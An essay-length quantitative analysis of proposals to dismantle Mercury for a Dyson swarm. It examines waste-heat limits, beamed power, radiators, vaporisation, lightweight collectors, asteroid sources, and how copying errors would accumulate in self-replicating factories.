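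Several simplifications make the times in the table too short. The most important is the assumption that w stays constant. This is reasonable for launcher losses, which fall with the energy needed for each launch, but not for crushing, melting and refining, which take about as much energy for the last kilogram as for the first. If the heat released per kilogram stays fixed while the surface shrinks, the total time triples, from 22,000 years to about 67,000 at w = 1 and from 200,000 years to about 600,000 at w = 9.

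Mercury's dense core adds a smaller correction. As miners removed the lighter outer rock, the average density of what remained would rise, and the equation for dM/dt shows that a denser planet loses mass more slowly. Treating the planet as a rocky shell around an iron core with 70 per cent of the mass lengthens all the estimated dismantling times by about a sixth.

The law also assumes a perfect emitter. Rock comes close to that, but clean liquid iron emits much less heat, so an exposed molten core would cool slowly unless something rougher or darker covered it.

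Armstrong and Sandberg give no figures for cooling the core. Suppose the core is 1,000 degrees too hot for the machines, and each kilogram releases 500 joules for every degree it cools. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* uses that value for Mercury's minerals. The core would then have to lose about 10²⁹ joules. With w = 1, this is about 6 per cent of the waste heat from lifting the planet. With w = 0.01, it is about six times the waste heat, and a surface at 1,000 K would need about 900 years to radiate the core's heat. So the 220 years in the table are possible only if most of the core leaves while it is still hot.

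Finally, the table assumes that the whole planet radiates at the stated temperature. Heat spreads only about eight metres through rock in a year, based on the essay's figure for silicates. Mines covering a tenth of Mercury could therefore effectively radiate from only a tenth of its surface, and the work would take ten times as long, unless pipes carried the heat across the rest of the planet.

### One square metre of ground

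A second calculation, which does not assume uniform density, gives a rough idea of how fast material would have to be removed on the 31-year schedule. Armstrong and Sandberg have most of Mercury's mass leaving in the last four years. Removing 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms in that time would require a rate of 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, or 35 kilograms a second from every square metre of the planet's original surface.

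Lifting 35 kilograms a second from each square metre of Mercury takes about 300 million watts, so every three square metres would need the output of a large power station just to lift the rock. For comparison, the Sun's surface radiates about 63 million watts per square metre.

At w = 9, the same square metre would also have to shed nearly 3 billion watts of heat. At 1,000 K it can radiate 57,000 watts, which is 50,000 times too little. Even at 3,000 K it can radiate only 4.6 million watts.

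The ground would fall by about 550 metres a day at first if the rock were as dense as the planet's average. Surface rock is less dense, so the ground would fall faster than that. The descent would also speed up as the planet shrank, because the same flow of material would come from a smaller area. Removing a planet with a radius of 2,440 kilometres in four years means an average descent of 1.7 kilometres a day. Any mine, launcher or power receiver would have to move down with the ground or hang above it.

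The heat-limited rate is much slower. At w = 1 and 1,000 K, about 6 grams would leave each square metre every second, and the ground would drop by about 10 centimetres a day at first. Machines could plausibly keep up, but they would have to mine Mercury's entire surface without a break for thousands of years.

Some planets are hot enough to lose rock without machines. In *Catastrophic Evaporation of Rocky Planets*, Perez-Becker and Chiang (2013) modelled small planets so close to their stars that rock on the day side, at more than about 2,000 K, vaporises and flows away as a wind. They found that planets with less than about twice Mercury's mass disintegrate completely, but that this can take up to 10 billion years. A planet that starts with Mercury's mass or less can survive for billions of years before losing most of its mass in a short final phase.

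*A Disintegrating Rocky Planet with Prominent Comet-like Tails Around a Bright Star* (2025) describes a planet that seems to be in that final phase. Its dust tail implies that the hottest part of the surface loses about half a gram per square metre every second. If the planet has a fiftieth of the Earth's mass, or a little over a third of Mercury's, it has about 2 million years left. The 31-year schedule would require removing material from each square metre 70,000 times as fast.

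These planets show that a surface can be hot enough to destroy most machinery while the planet still takes millions of years to disappear. They don't test the dismantling plan, because starlight heats them and no machinery is launching their rock into space. Raising Mercury's surface to 2,000 K would let a dismantling project radiate more heat, but evaporation would remove very little rock. At 3,000 K, rock would evaporate far faster, but much of the vapour would fall back or condense on anything cooler than the ground, including the machines.

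### Whether sunlight can deliver so much power

In another online discussion of the plan, a critic with a background in optics argued that even delivering 10²⁴ watts to Mercury would break the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make a target brighter than the light's source. If they could, sunlight could heat an object until it was hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy.

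This is correct for mirrors. At best, mirrors could surround Mercury with images of the Sun's surface, so that every part of the planet received sunlight as intense as at the Sun's surface. Mercury would then reach the Sun's surface temperature, about 5,770 K, and absorb 4.7 × 10²¹ watts. The 31-year schedule needs about 200 times as much power.

The critic put the limit far lower, at around 10¹⁵ watts, and concluded that the plan exceeded it by nine orders of magnitude. That limit cannot be right, since more than a hundred times as much sunlight falls on Mercury without any mirrors. The critic got it by taking the Sun's radius as half a million times Mercury's, when it is about 285 times. This error also seems to have led to a later estimate in the same discussion that the project would need radiators with over a billion times Mercury's surface area. Radiating 10²⁴ watts at 1,000 K would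 take about 240,000 times the planet's surface area.

Sandberg replied that the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity or microwave beams, and receivers on Mercury would convert the beams back, so the plan does not rely on focusing sunlight on the planet. The confusion may have come from the preprint's mirrors, which focus sunlight on engines in space. Sandberg also accepted that waste heat is hard to remove and could slow mining that is too concentrated in one place.

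The critic answered that conversion made no difference, because the second law covers every way of concentrating energy. This argument fails because the second law limits what heat can do without any other effect, and the collectors also release most of the sunlight's energy into space as heat at a much lower temperature.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, explains how a collector can turn part of the energy in sunlight into work. Sunlight carries entropy, a measure of disorder that a machine can increase but never destroy. Cool heat carries more entropy per joule than hot heat, so the collector can shed all the incoming entropy by releasing only part of the energy as cool waste heat, and use the rest as work. Wright counts a radio beam that leaves the swarm as work because it carries almost no entropy, and a microwave beam aimed at Mercury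 counts as work for the same reason.

The largest share of sunlight that can become work is 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_h is the temperature of the Sun's surface and T_c is that of the collector's waste heat. A flat collector at Mercury's distance that converts a third of the light to work and radiates the rest from both faces would settle at about 480 K, where the limit is 92 per cent. A stricter limit for engines running at maximum power, 1 − √(T_c/T_h), is 71 per cent. At one-third efficiency, the waste heat carries away about eight times the entropy that arrived with the sunlight, so the plan easily satisfies the second law.

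Energy delivered as work is not subject to this temperature limit. A solar panel on Earth can power an electric arc hotter than the surface of the Sun, and a large enough swarm could in principle deliver 10²⁴ watts to Mercury. Beaming power this way avoids the optical limit but makes the heat problem worse, because it could vaporise Mercury, which mirrors could never heat above 5,770 K.

Beaming also sets a minimum for the waste ratio, w, because the receivers on the planet heat up too. Bradbury suggested using lasers of a single colour, which solar cells absorb much better than ordinary sunlight, and guessed that the cells would convert 70 to 90 per cent of the beam into electricity. The rest would become heat on Mercury, giving a w of between 0.11 and 0.43 even if the mines and launchers wasted nothing. With a surface at 1,000 K, removing Mercury would take between 2,500 and 9,500 years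 because of that heat alone.

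## Moving the heat elsewhere or lifting less mass

Bradbury and Leitl discussed most of the possible remedies in their 1999 argument over the heat limit. Bradbury guessed that the waste heat would go first into the planet, then into the departing material, and last into radiators on tall stalks. If that was not enough, he suggested, the builders could vaporise Mercury and condense the vapour. He admitted that these ideas needed deeper calculation, and most of them do poorly when the numbers are worked out. Refining the rock in orbit helps more, and making the collectors much lighter helps most.

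### Refining in orbit

Factories in space can shed heat easily because they can spread out. A radiator that weighs 5 kilograms per square metre, runs at 600 K and radiates from one face sheds about 1.5 kilowatts for each kilogram of its own mass. If refining a kilogram of rock releases 50 million joules, a kilogram of radiator can shed that heat in under ten hours and then be reused for the next kilogram of rock.

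The radiators therefore hardly slow the growth of the industry. NASA's lunar factory would use about 540 million joules for each kilogram of new factory, which a kilogram of radiator could shed as heat in a little over four days. A factory that copied itself in a year would need only about 12 grams of radiator per kilogram of machinery. The total radiator area would also grow with the number of factories, whereas the area of Mercury's surface is fixed.

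If all the processing moved into orbit, only digging and launching would still waste energy on the planet. If the launchers wasted as much energy as they put into lifting, the waste ratio *w* would fall from 9 to 1, and the time to remove Mercury from 200,000 years to 22,000.

But refining in orbit means the launchers have to lift the useless rock too. Mercury's rock contains a kilogram of aluminium in every 10 to 20 kilograms, and lifting that much rock at *w* = 1 would release 90 to 180 million joules of heat on the planet. Smelting the aluminium on the ground and lifting only the metal would release perhaps 60 to 100 million, since about 30 million of the 80 million joules used in smelting stay in the metal as chemical energy. Refining in orbit is better only if the builders can use most of what they lift.

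### Heat that leaves with the rock

Bradbury called Mercury "a good starting point" for waste heat, because hot rock would soften and flow, making its elements easier to separate. But the planet can't hold much of that heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the Sun's full output, spread evenly through Mercury, would warm it by more than one degree a second. The 10²⁴ watts that the 31-year plan reaches would warm it by 1,000 degrees in about two days. That warming would absorb 1.6 × 10²⁹ joules, or about 9 per cent of the waste heat from removing the planet at *w* = 1. Even this assumes that pumps could carry the heat down to the core, since conduction would take far too long.

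Launching the rock while it is hot would carry some of the heat off the planet. Rock heated by 1,500 degrees after mining carries away about 1.5 million joules per kilogram. At *w* = 1, the launchers at first waste 9 million joules per kilogram, so hot cargo would remove a sixth of that heat and speed up the work by a fifth. At *w* = 9, it would speed up the work by only 2 per cent.

If the machinery wasted little enough energy, the cargo could carry off all the waste heat, and the surface would no longer limit the work. This would take a *w* of about 0.17, or a combined efficiency of 86 per cent for the receivers, diggers and launchers. Bradbury guessed that the receivers alone would be 70 to 90 per cent efficient.

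Heating the rock is harder than this suggests, because a launcher running at 700 K can't on its own warm rock above 700 K. Rock that starts at 400 K can therefore absorb only 0.3 million joules per kilogram, which lowers the allowable *w* to 0.03. Heat pumps could make the rock hotter, but moving a joule from 700 K to 1,900 K takes at least 1.7 joules of work, which also ends up as heat in the rock.

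Leitl doubted that launchers could handle much hot cargo, since their coils already get hot. Bradbury suggested freezing the outside of each molten load just long enough to launch it, or pouring the melt into crucibles of sapphire or tungsten carbide. Sapphire is aluminium oxide, so Mercury could supply it. The crucibles don't have to last the whole trip, because a load that melts through can cool wherever someone collects it.

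Sending heat away with the cargo works best near the surface, where the rock is cool enough to absorb it. Rock near the core is probably more than 1,000 degrees hotter already. Launching that rock hot avoids having to cool it, but it can absorb little more heat from the machines. A plan also can't count both the heat stored in the planet and the heat that leaves with the cargo, because both use the same rock's capacity to absorb heat.

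### Radiators on stalks

Bradbury's stalks would be made of diamondoid, a diamond-like material that machines would assemble atom by atom. They would grow from the bottom, lifting the radiators as the project needed more cooling, and coolant would circulate through them. Gaps in the radiators would let power beams reach the ground.

Packing more radiators into the same space would not help much, because they would radiate heat onto one another. The heat has to leave through the outer surface of the whole structure, so the stalks must be very tall. The table assumes *w* = 1 and radiators at 1,000 K that stay at the same height while the planet shrinks beneath them.

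| Height of the stalks | Radiating area, compared with Mercury's surface | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 2,440 km | 4 times | 3,400 years |
| 22,000 km | 100 times | 130 years |
| 140,000 km | 3,400 times | 4 years |

The mass of the radiators is a small problem. At 5 kilograms per square metre, those in the middle row would have about a ten-millionth of Mercury's mass.

The coolant is much heavier. For every square metre of ground, the pipes would have to carry nearly 6 million watts upwards. A liquid that gives up 300,000 joules per kilogram would have to flow at 19 kilograms a second. At ten metres a second, the trip up would take 25 days, so the rising and returning coolant would total about 2 per cent of Mercury's mass. The pressure at the bottom of an unbroken column would be about 80,000 atmospheres if the liquid were as dense as water. Engineers could divide the column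 into thousands of separate loops, but each loop would have to pass its heat to the next at a slightly lower temperature.

The stalks would also have to stand up. On Earth, a space elevator could hang from an orbit that keeps pace with the ground, but Mercury turns so slowly that this orbit would be about 240,000 kilometres out, beyond the region where its gravity dominates the Sun's. The stalks would therefore have to be towers, in compression. A straight steel column 22,000 kilometres high would put about 63 billion pascals on its base, dozens of times what good steel can bear. Flawless diamond might withstand its own load of about 28 billion pascals, which explains Bradbury's choice of material, but nobody can make diamond towers. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers holding up heat exchangers with orbital rings, fast-moving bands around the planet that support stationary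 platforms, but leaves open how much energy it would take to keep the rings stable.

Leitl's version put the launchers at the tops of the stalks, where they would face mostly cold sky. Motors spread along the stalks could radiate their own heat directly instead of sending it up through pipes, but the design still needs the towers.

### Catching rock from orbit

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes another way to keep most of the launch heat off the planet. Machines would throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy, cup-shaped satellite would catch it while passing. Throwing a kilogram 500 metres up takes less than 2,000 joules, compared with 9 million for a full launch. If digging and crushing released another 100,000 joules per kilogram, dismantling the whole planet would take about 740 years at 1,000 K, and the first thousandth would take a few months.

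Catching the rock would heat and slow the satellite. They would meet at more than 4 kilometres a second, and each kilogram of rock would hit with about twice the energy of a kilogram of TNT. An iron scoop weighing 100 times as much as its catch would warm by about 180 degrees on each pass, and could radiate that heat away afterwards. It would also lose momentum, and regaining it by throwing rock backwards at 10 kilometres a second would use up about two-fifths of the catch. The essay doesn't settle how large the scoops would have to be to survive, or how soon they could make another pass. A scoop that broke up on impact would leave debris in the path of all the others.

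### Vaporising the planet

Heating and vaporising a kilogram of rock or iron takes roughly 10 million joules, about as much as lifting it off Mercury. But the vapour carries the heat away, so the launch machinery doesn't have to survive on the surface. Bradbury considered vaporising the easiest approach, though he suspected it wasted energy and preferred to launch selected materials.

Hot vapour does not leave Mercury by itself. At 3,000 K, iron atoms move at about 1.1 kilometres a second on average, but escaping the planet takes about 4.3. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* finds average speeds of 6 kilometres a second for iron and 8.6 for silicon at 97,000 K, the temperature the planet would reach with the Sun's full output. It suggests that 1/256 of that output might be enough, because speed rises with only the eighth root of power. The average silicon atom could escape at that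 power, but the average iron atom would need about a sixteenth of the Sun's output. The paper notes that a minority of faster atoms would escape sooner.

The essay also proposes heating Mercury with mirrors, which can't bring it above 5,770 K. A simple energy budget puts the minimum time to dismantle the planet at about a century, assuming that mirrors fill Mercury's whole sky with images of the Sun, the surface stays at 3,000 K, and all the energy it doesn't radiate goes into vaporising and lifting material. Beamed power could be faster, but the beams would have to get through the vapour.

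Leitl asked how anyone would catch all the material. Bradbury suggested letting it spread out first. At 100,000 kilometres from the source, a flow of about 10¹⁷ kilograms a second would thin to roughly one kilogram per square metre each second. Progressively cooler meshes could then collect different elements at different distances, somewhat as happened in the early solar system. To get rid of the heat, he proposed a sphere of diamondoid radiators 20 million kilometres in radius, which could radiate the Sun's entire output at about 1,080 K.

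At Bradbury's one kilogram per square metre, the sphere would weigh 5 × 10²¹ kilograms, or 1.5 per cent of Mercury. The builders would need most of it in place before they began. They could make a complete swarm of ten-gram collectors with a twelfth as much material. If the work took a century, the condensers would need only about 250 times Mercury's surface area. The condensers would still have to catch nearly all the vapour before it coated the mirrors or blocked the beams.

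### Collectors that weigh ten grams

Lighter collectors avoid most of this, because the builders can leave nearly all of Mercury where it is. The 3.92 kilograms per square metre in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is how much material is available, not how much a collector needs. Bradbury's 11-day estimate used panels of one kilogram per square metre, and Bradbury wanted to launch only the materials absolutely needed in space.

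The table shows how long it would take to lift the material for a complete swarm with Mercury's surface at 1,000 K, if the builders could use everything they lifted.

| Mass per square metre | Design | Share of Mercury | Time at *w* = 1 | Time at *w* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg | Half of Mercury, spread evenly | 50% | 11,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 1 kg | Bradbury's panels | 13% | 2,800 years | 26,000 years |
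| 100 g | Binder's solar film | 1.3% | 280 years | 2,600 years |
| 10 g | Foil with light supports | 0.13% | 28 years | 260 years |
| 0.78 g | Foil held up by sunlight | 0.01% | 2 years | 20 years |

At 10 grams per square metre, lifting the material for a full swarm takes 28 years, or 57 if half of the material is unusable. Lifting enough to catch one per cent of the Sun's light takes between three and four months. Lifting the material for the full swarm requires about as much energy as the Sun emits in ten seconds.

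The lifting time depends heavily on what the collectors are made of. If all ten grams had to be aluminium, lifting would take 190 to 320 years if the metal were smelted on the ground, and 280 to 570 years if the raw rock were lifted. But a mirror needs very little metal. Leitl mentioned a foil 0.1 micrometres thick that would reflect about 95 per cent of the light, and an aluminium layer that thin weighs a quarter of a gram per square metre. Ten grams of Mercury's rock contain two to four times that much aluminium. The supports could be glass or magnesium, so most of the rock would be usable. The estimate of 28 to 57 years depends on a design like this.

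### Whether foil can do the job

A thin foil mirror doesn't need to be rigid in orbit, though *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* asks whether a sheet of iron a few micrometres thick could be. The main steady force on it is the pressure of sunlight, which at Mercury's distance pushes on a square kilometre of mirror with about 60 newtons, the weight of a 6-kilogram object on Earth. A film one micrometre thick, stretched across 100 metres and allowed to sag by one metre, would be under a stress of about 75,000 pascals, and ordinary aluminium can bear a thousand times that. Struts or a slow spin could keep the film taut. Japan's IKAROS spacecraft used spin to spread a 14-metre-wide plastic sail in 2010, and its film weighed about 11 grams per square metre. But focusing light accurately takes a better surface than sailing does, and nobody has shown that a foil this thin can keep one over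 a square kilometre.

Producing power is much harder than redirecting light with mirrors, because a heat engine that turns a third of the light into work has to shed about 6 kilowatts of heat for each square metre of mirror. With radiators like the orbital factory's, that takes about 4 kilograms of radiator per square metre of mirror, which happens to be Armstrong and Sandberg's entire mass budget. Concentrating the light on fewer engines doesn't reduce the total heat. In his plans for giant computers around the Sun, Bradbury likewise expected the radiators to outweigh the computers. Even a swarm that used only one per cent of the Sun's light this way would need 1.7 × 10²¹ kilograms of radiators, and lifting that from Mercury at *w* = 1 would take more than a century.

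Solar cells could stay within ten grams per square metre, because a flat sheet radiates heat from both faces. Silicon 2 micrometres thick weighs less than 5 grams per square metre. But at Mercury's distance, a sheet facing the Sun settles at around 500 K, and silicon cells lose roughly 0.4 per cent of their output for each degree of warming, so they would lose about four-fifths of their usual power. NASA's MESSENGER probe kept its solar panels cooler by covering about two-thirds of their area with mirrors. The swarm's builders could do the same and give up much of the power, or they could put the collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The larger sphere would need 6.7 times the area, raising the 28 years to about 190.

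The film's poor efficiency would hardly slow the lifting. At *w* = 1 and 1,000 K, Mercury can use only about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ watts, and two millionths of a complete swarm could supply that with film that is 1 per cent efficient. Poor efficiency would, however, limit the power available afterwards. If heat on Mercury were the only limit, a very light swarm could plausibly intercept all of the Sun's light within decades, but turning a third of that light into useful power may take far more material.

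Collectors below one gram per square metre could hover at any distance from the Sun, since its light and gravity weaken at the same rate. Engineers call such an object a statite. Centauri Dreams' *stability of interstellar big dumb objects* (2026) reports work by McInnes on a "Dyson bubble" of large statite reflectors, which could be made stable without active control. But at 0.78 grams per square metre, an aluminium sheet would be 0.3 micrometres thick, with no mass left for cells, wires or supports. A perfect mirror gets twice the push from sunlight and could weigh twice as much, but it would collect no power.

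Thin collectors would also wear out, because the solar wind knocks atoms off metal surfaces. By rough estimates, a coating 0.1 micrometres thick would last a few centuries at Mercury's distance from the Sun. That is long enough to finish the work, but a permanent swarm would need steady replacement. Collisions could destroy the swarm sooner. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes the astronomer Brian Lacki's study of unmaintained swarms, whose members collide and grind one another to dust.

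### Leaving Mercury alone

Sandberg has moved towards lighter designs since 2013. In a later online discussion he preferred statite-style foil to heavier collectors, and joked that this made Mercury safe, because the largest asteroids would be enough. Their mass is indeed sufficient, since Ceres alone could supply a swarm of ten grams per square metre twice over. The whole asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, or 57 grams for every square metre of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Sandberg also said he had come to favour heat engines over solar cells, which is hard to reconcile with foil because the engines' radiators would weigh far more than the foil. He worried less about heat than about how to schedule the machines.

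Leitl had already called asteroids "fundamentally much easier" in 1999. Their weak gravity means launching takes almost no energy, and radiators can float beside a small asteroid without towers. Sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury. Bradbury counted this against the idea because it would slow early growth, but it matters much less with thin collectors. Even at that distance, a ten-gram collector could gather the energy used to process its material, 81 million joules per kilogram, in about four hours. Moving the finished collectors in to Mercury's distance from the Sun would take about a year on an ordinary transfer orbit.

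*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on space governance, rebuilds Armstrong and Sandberg's model with asteroids as the source of material, accounts for refining, and tries shorter processing delays and a swarm closer to the Sun. It estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, and its author thinks that anyone building one is unlikely to dismantle Mercury. The model is unpublished, and the author calls the range a subjective opinion. Moving the swarm inwards saves material, since halving the distance cuts the area to a quarter, but a flat collector at 500 K would then heat up to about 700 K. Kokotajlo, whose four-year estimate left out heat, suggested in a comment on the post that mining many cold asteroids might make it safe to ignore. That seems right for a ten-gram swarm, but asteroids could not supply a plan that needs all of Mercury's mass, because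 the whole belt holds less than one per cent as much.

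## Errors that build up as machines copy machines

The machines that process the rock, whether it comes from Mercury or the asteroids, have to multiply through about 55 doublings. Nearly all of them would come from factories that no person had ever visited. Mistakes could enter in three ways. Stored instructions can become corrupted. Tools and measuring instruments can wear or drift, so that the tools and instruments made with them are slightly worse. The original design can contain a flaw that every copy shares. Engineers already know how to prevent almost all corruption of instructions. Uncorrected drift could make the project take several times as long, and a shared flaw could stop every machine at about the same time.

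### Copying the instructions

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself by using a complete description of itself twice. *From Idea to Reality* explains that a building unit reads the description as instructions for making the new machine, and a copying unit then duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on without end. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a simulated machine that uses its instruction tape in both ways.

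This split also keeps damage from spreading, because a machine that works from a description can have a dented gear and still build one without the dent. Freitas and Merkle relay a warning that a machine that instead copied itself by examining its own parts would pass its accidental variations on to its copies.

Digital descriptions are also easy to check. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the number. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random corruption about once in 10⁷⁷ cases, while 55 doublings from a single machine produce fewer than 10¹⁷ copies. A factory that found a mismatch could fetch the file again from a master copy. Freitas and Merkle suggest using the checksum as an activation key, so that a machine with altered instructions could not build anything.

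In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposes storing the instructions in core rope memory, which represents each bit by whether a wire runs through or around a magnetic ring. This memory is very reliable in space, but it holds only 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, the 34-gigabyte description of NASA's lunar factory would fill a cube 48 metres on a side. A 100-tonne factory would need denser memory, protected by error-correcting codes.

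The checking equipment can fail too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) describes von Neumann's solution, which was to run several copies of a circuit, take a majority vote, and apply the same method to the circuits that count the votes. If each level of voting turns an error rate of ε into 3ε², a rate of one in a thousand falls to three in a million after one level and about three in 100 billion after two. Real hardware can fall short of this. The same essay reports a 2005 analysis by Sterpone and Violante, in which up to 13 per cent of radiation faults in one kind of chip could escape triple redundancy by corrupting the memory that configures the chip.

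### Eigen's error threshold

Living things have no clean master file to fall back on. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately they must copy their genes to avoid losing them. Suppose a working original multiplies *s* times as fast as its faulty copies, its description is ν units long, and copying gets each unit wrong with probability μ. A whole copy is correct with a probability of about e^(−μν). The original holds its place only if *s* × e^(−μν) is greater than 1, so the highest tolerable error rate is

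μ_max = ln *s* / ν.

For a description of 100 units and an original that multiplies ten times as fast as its faulty copies, the limit on copying errors is 2.3 per cent per unit. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that above this limit, faulty copies crowd out the original, which then survives, if at all, only through chance errors that restore it. The limit is higher if some changes are harmless. If half of them are, a formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* puts it at 4.6 per cent.

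The limit is inversely proportional to the length of the description. (*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* calls this relationship exponential, but the formula doesn't support that.) For the lunar factory's 272 billion bits, again with *s* = 10, the limit is about one wrong bit in 118 billion. Human cells, after proofreading and repair, make roughly one error per billion to ten billion DNA letters, so the factory's description would have to be copied at least ten times as accurately. Ordinary digital storage with checksums easily achieves that accuracy.

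Selection can also favour less reliable machines. Suppose one of the first 32 factories skips its inspections, doubles 10 per cent faster as a result, and builds copies that do the same. By the time the others have doubled 50 more times, its descendants have doubled 55 times and make up about half of the industry. Freitas and Merkle therefore want designs that cannot evolve. They quote Eric Drexler's view that mechanical replicators are brittle, so a small change usually breaks them. In his view, building one that could evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Brittleness helps against random changes to a design, but less against a factory that works normally and checks its products badly.

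### Tools that build worse tools

Checksums can't detect a worn cutting tool. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes it likely to build arms with the same error, even though the blueprint hasn't changed.

Whether such errors build up depends on how much of the parent's error each copy inherits. Suppose each new machine adds an error of one micrometre to what it inherits. If it inherits half its parent's error, the total never exceeds two micrometres. If it inherits the whole error, the total reaches 55 micrometres after 55 generations. If copying magnifies the inherited error by 10 per cent each time, the total reaches nearly two millimetres by then, which would ruin most machinery.

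*The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) describes a simulation in which a two-jointed robot arm assembled another arm from finished parts. A copy counted as successful if every part lay within an allowed tolerance. Without correction, errors could grow from one generation to the next until copying failed. When the arm used feedback to correct its errors, copying continued successfully. The simulation did not include the mining, smelting and machining that a Mercury factory would have to do.

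### Kowald's error catastrophe

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, used physical copying errors to explain why no alien self-copying probes seem to have reached the solar system. Kowald began with ribosomes, which build proteins in cells and are themselves partly made of protein, so a faulty ribosome can help to build faultier ones. In models from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

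For probes, Kowald used a deliberately simple model in which each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's ability to function. Copying slows as that ability falls, and stops at 10 per cent. The first copy takes 500 years, and each probe then takes 500 years to fly five light years to the next star. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light years, because copying stops after 45 generations.

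If this model applied directly to Mercury, the industry would stop growing about ten doublings early, at a thousandth of its planned size. But the 5 per cent loss is an illustration, and no measurement supports it. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to copy itself indefinitely, but argues that they wouldn't, because extra precision takes time and equipment and few people would pay for exploration that outlasts them by tens of thousands of years. This argument has an obvious weakness as an answer to the question about aliens, since one civilisation that did pay could fill the galaxy.

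Kowald's paper seems to have drawn no direct published reply. The closest is *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which models mutant probes that prey on the others and concludes that mutation can't explain the absence of aliens. Predation is a different danger from worn tools, and the 2022 paper allows that mutation might also corrupt a probe's instructions. Freitas and Merkle wrote about copying accuracy more than a decade before Kowald, but mainly as a safety measure to stop machines from changing into something else.

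On Mercury, the economic argument favours copying accurately enough to complete the 55 doublings the project needs. The factories would also be close enough to exchange parts and check one another's measurements, unlike Kowald's probes, which are light years apart. In Kowald's model, a loss of more than about 4 per cent per generation would stop the industry before the 55th generation. With a loss of 1 per cent, the 55 generations would take about 77 times as long as one error-free generation.

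Even these figures are too pessimistic if older machines keep working. If every machine makes one copy in each round, then after 55 rounds only one machine is 55 copying steps from the seed, and the average machine is 27.5 steps away. If no machine wears out and each keeps making copies as fast as its own quality allows, Kowald's 5 per cent loss makes the project a little over twice as long but does not stop it.

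### What errors add to the schedule

Failed copies and drift affect the schedule in different ways. If a share *f* of new machines fail, each round multiplies the stock by 2 − *f* instead of 2. If every generation instead takes 1 per cent longer than the one before, the delays compound, and 55 generations take

(1.01⁵⁵ − 1) / 0.01 = 73

times as long as the first. The table compares the two, using 18 months for the first doubling, the middle of the likely range for Mercury.

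| Error | Total, in first doubling times | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 82 |
| A tenth of copies fail | 60 | 90 |
| Half of copies fail | 95 | 140 |
| Nine-tenths of copies fail | 400 | 600 |
| Each generation takes 1% longer than the last | 73 | 110 |
| Each generation takes 2% longer | 99 | 150 |
| Each generation takes 5% longer | 270 | 410 |

A factory that scraps half of its output would finish well before one that loses 5 per cent of its speed in each generation. Scrapping is tolerable because the parent machine survives and can build another copy. The drift figures are closer to a worst case, because they assume that the whole industry slows to the pace of its newest machines.

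Breakdowns of working machines also slow growth. If half of all copies failed and a tenth of the existing machines broke down in each round, the stock would grow by only 40 per cent a round, and the project would need 114 rounds. Growth would stop if the average machine produced less than one working replacement in its lifetime. Freitas and Merkle list the quantities that determine this, including the time to make a copy, the average time before a machine fails, and the expected number of copies it makes in its lifetime. Nobody has measured any of them for a complete self-copying factory.

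### Trading speed for accuracy

Inspection makes each generation slower but can shorten the project. If it lengthened each generation by 10 per cent but cut the share of copies that fail from 50 to 10 per cent, the total would fall from 95 doubling times to 66. Eliminating a 1 per cent drift would be worthwhile even if it made every generation up to a third longer. With a 5 per cent drift, recalibrating everything after every ten generations would reduce the total from 270 doubling times to about 68, or 73 if each of the five recalibrations stopped the industry for a full doubling time.

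Recalibration works only if the reference is better than the machine, and a gauge copied from an older gauge can inherit its error. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* points out that metrologists avoid this by tying their units to constants of nature. Since 2019 all seven base units have been defined this way, including the metre, which is based on the speed of light. A factory with a good clock and laser could therefore check lengths without relying on its parent's gauges. Machinists can also make parts more accurate than their tools, for example by grinding three metal plates against one another in pairs until all three are flat. Other properties, such as the purity of silicon or the strength of a weld, need their own tests and equipment.

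Errors can also slow machines down. Gunawi et al. studied computer hardware that keeps running but at reduced speed, and found that repeatedly masking corrupt data can cause such a slowdown. A factory on Mercury might likewise meet all its tolerances by remaking more and more parts, so inspectors would have to track production time as well as the quality of the parts.

Present-day factories do much of this checking by machine, but they can't run for long without people. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* described a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate production fully. Its robotic cells, which included machine tools, cleaners and measuring machines, often ran for more than six hours without human help, though some needed frequent attention. By comparison, an 18-month doubling time is about 13,000 hours. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* suggests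 that methods for machines to inspect and repair one another might prove "vital".

### Fewer steps from the original

Errors have fewer chances to build up if each machine makes many copies. If every factory built 1,000 others, six generations would be enough for the whole project, and the industry could tolerate much more drift per generation. Ellery calculates that reaching a population of 1.5 million machines takes 20 or 21 generations with one offspring each and 13 with two.

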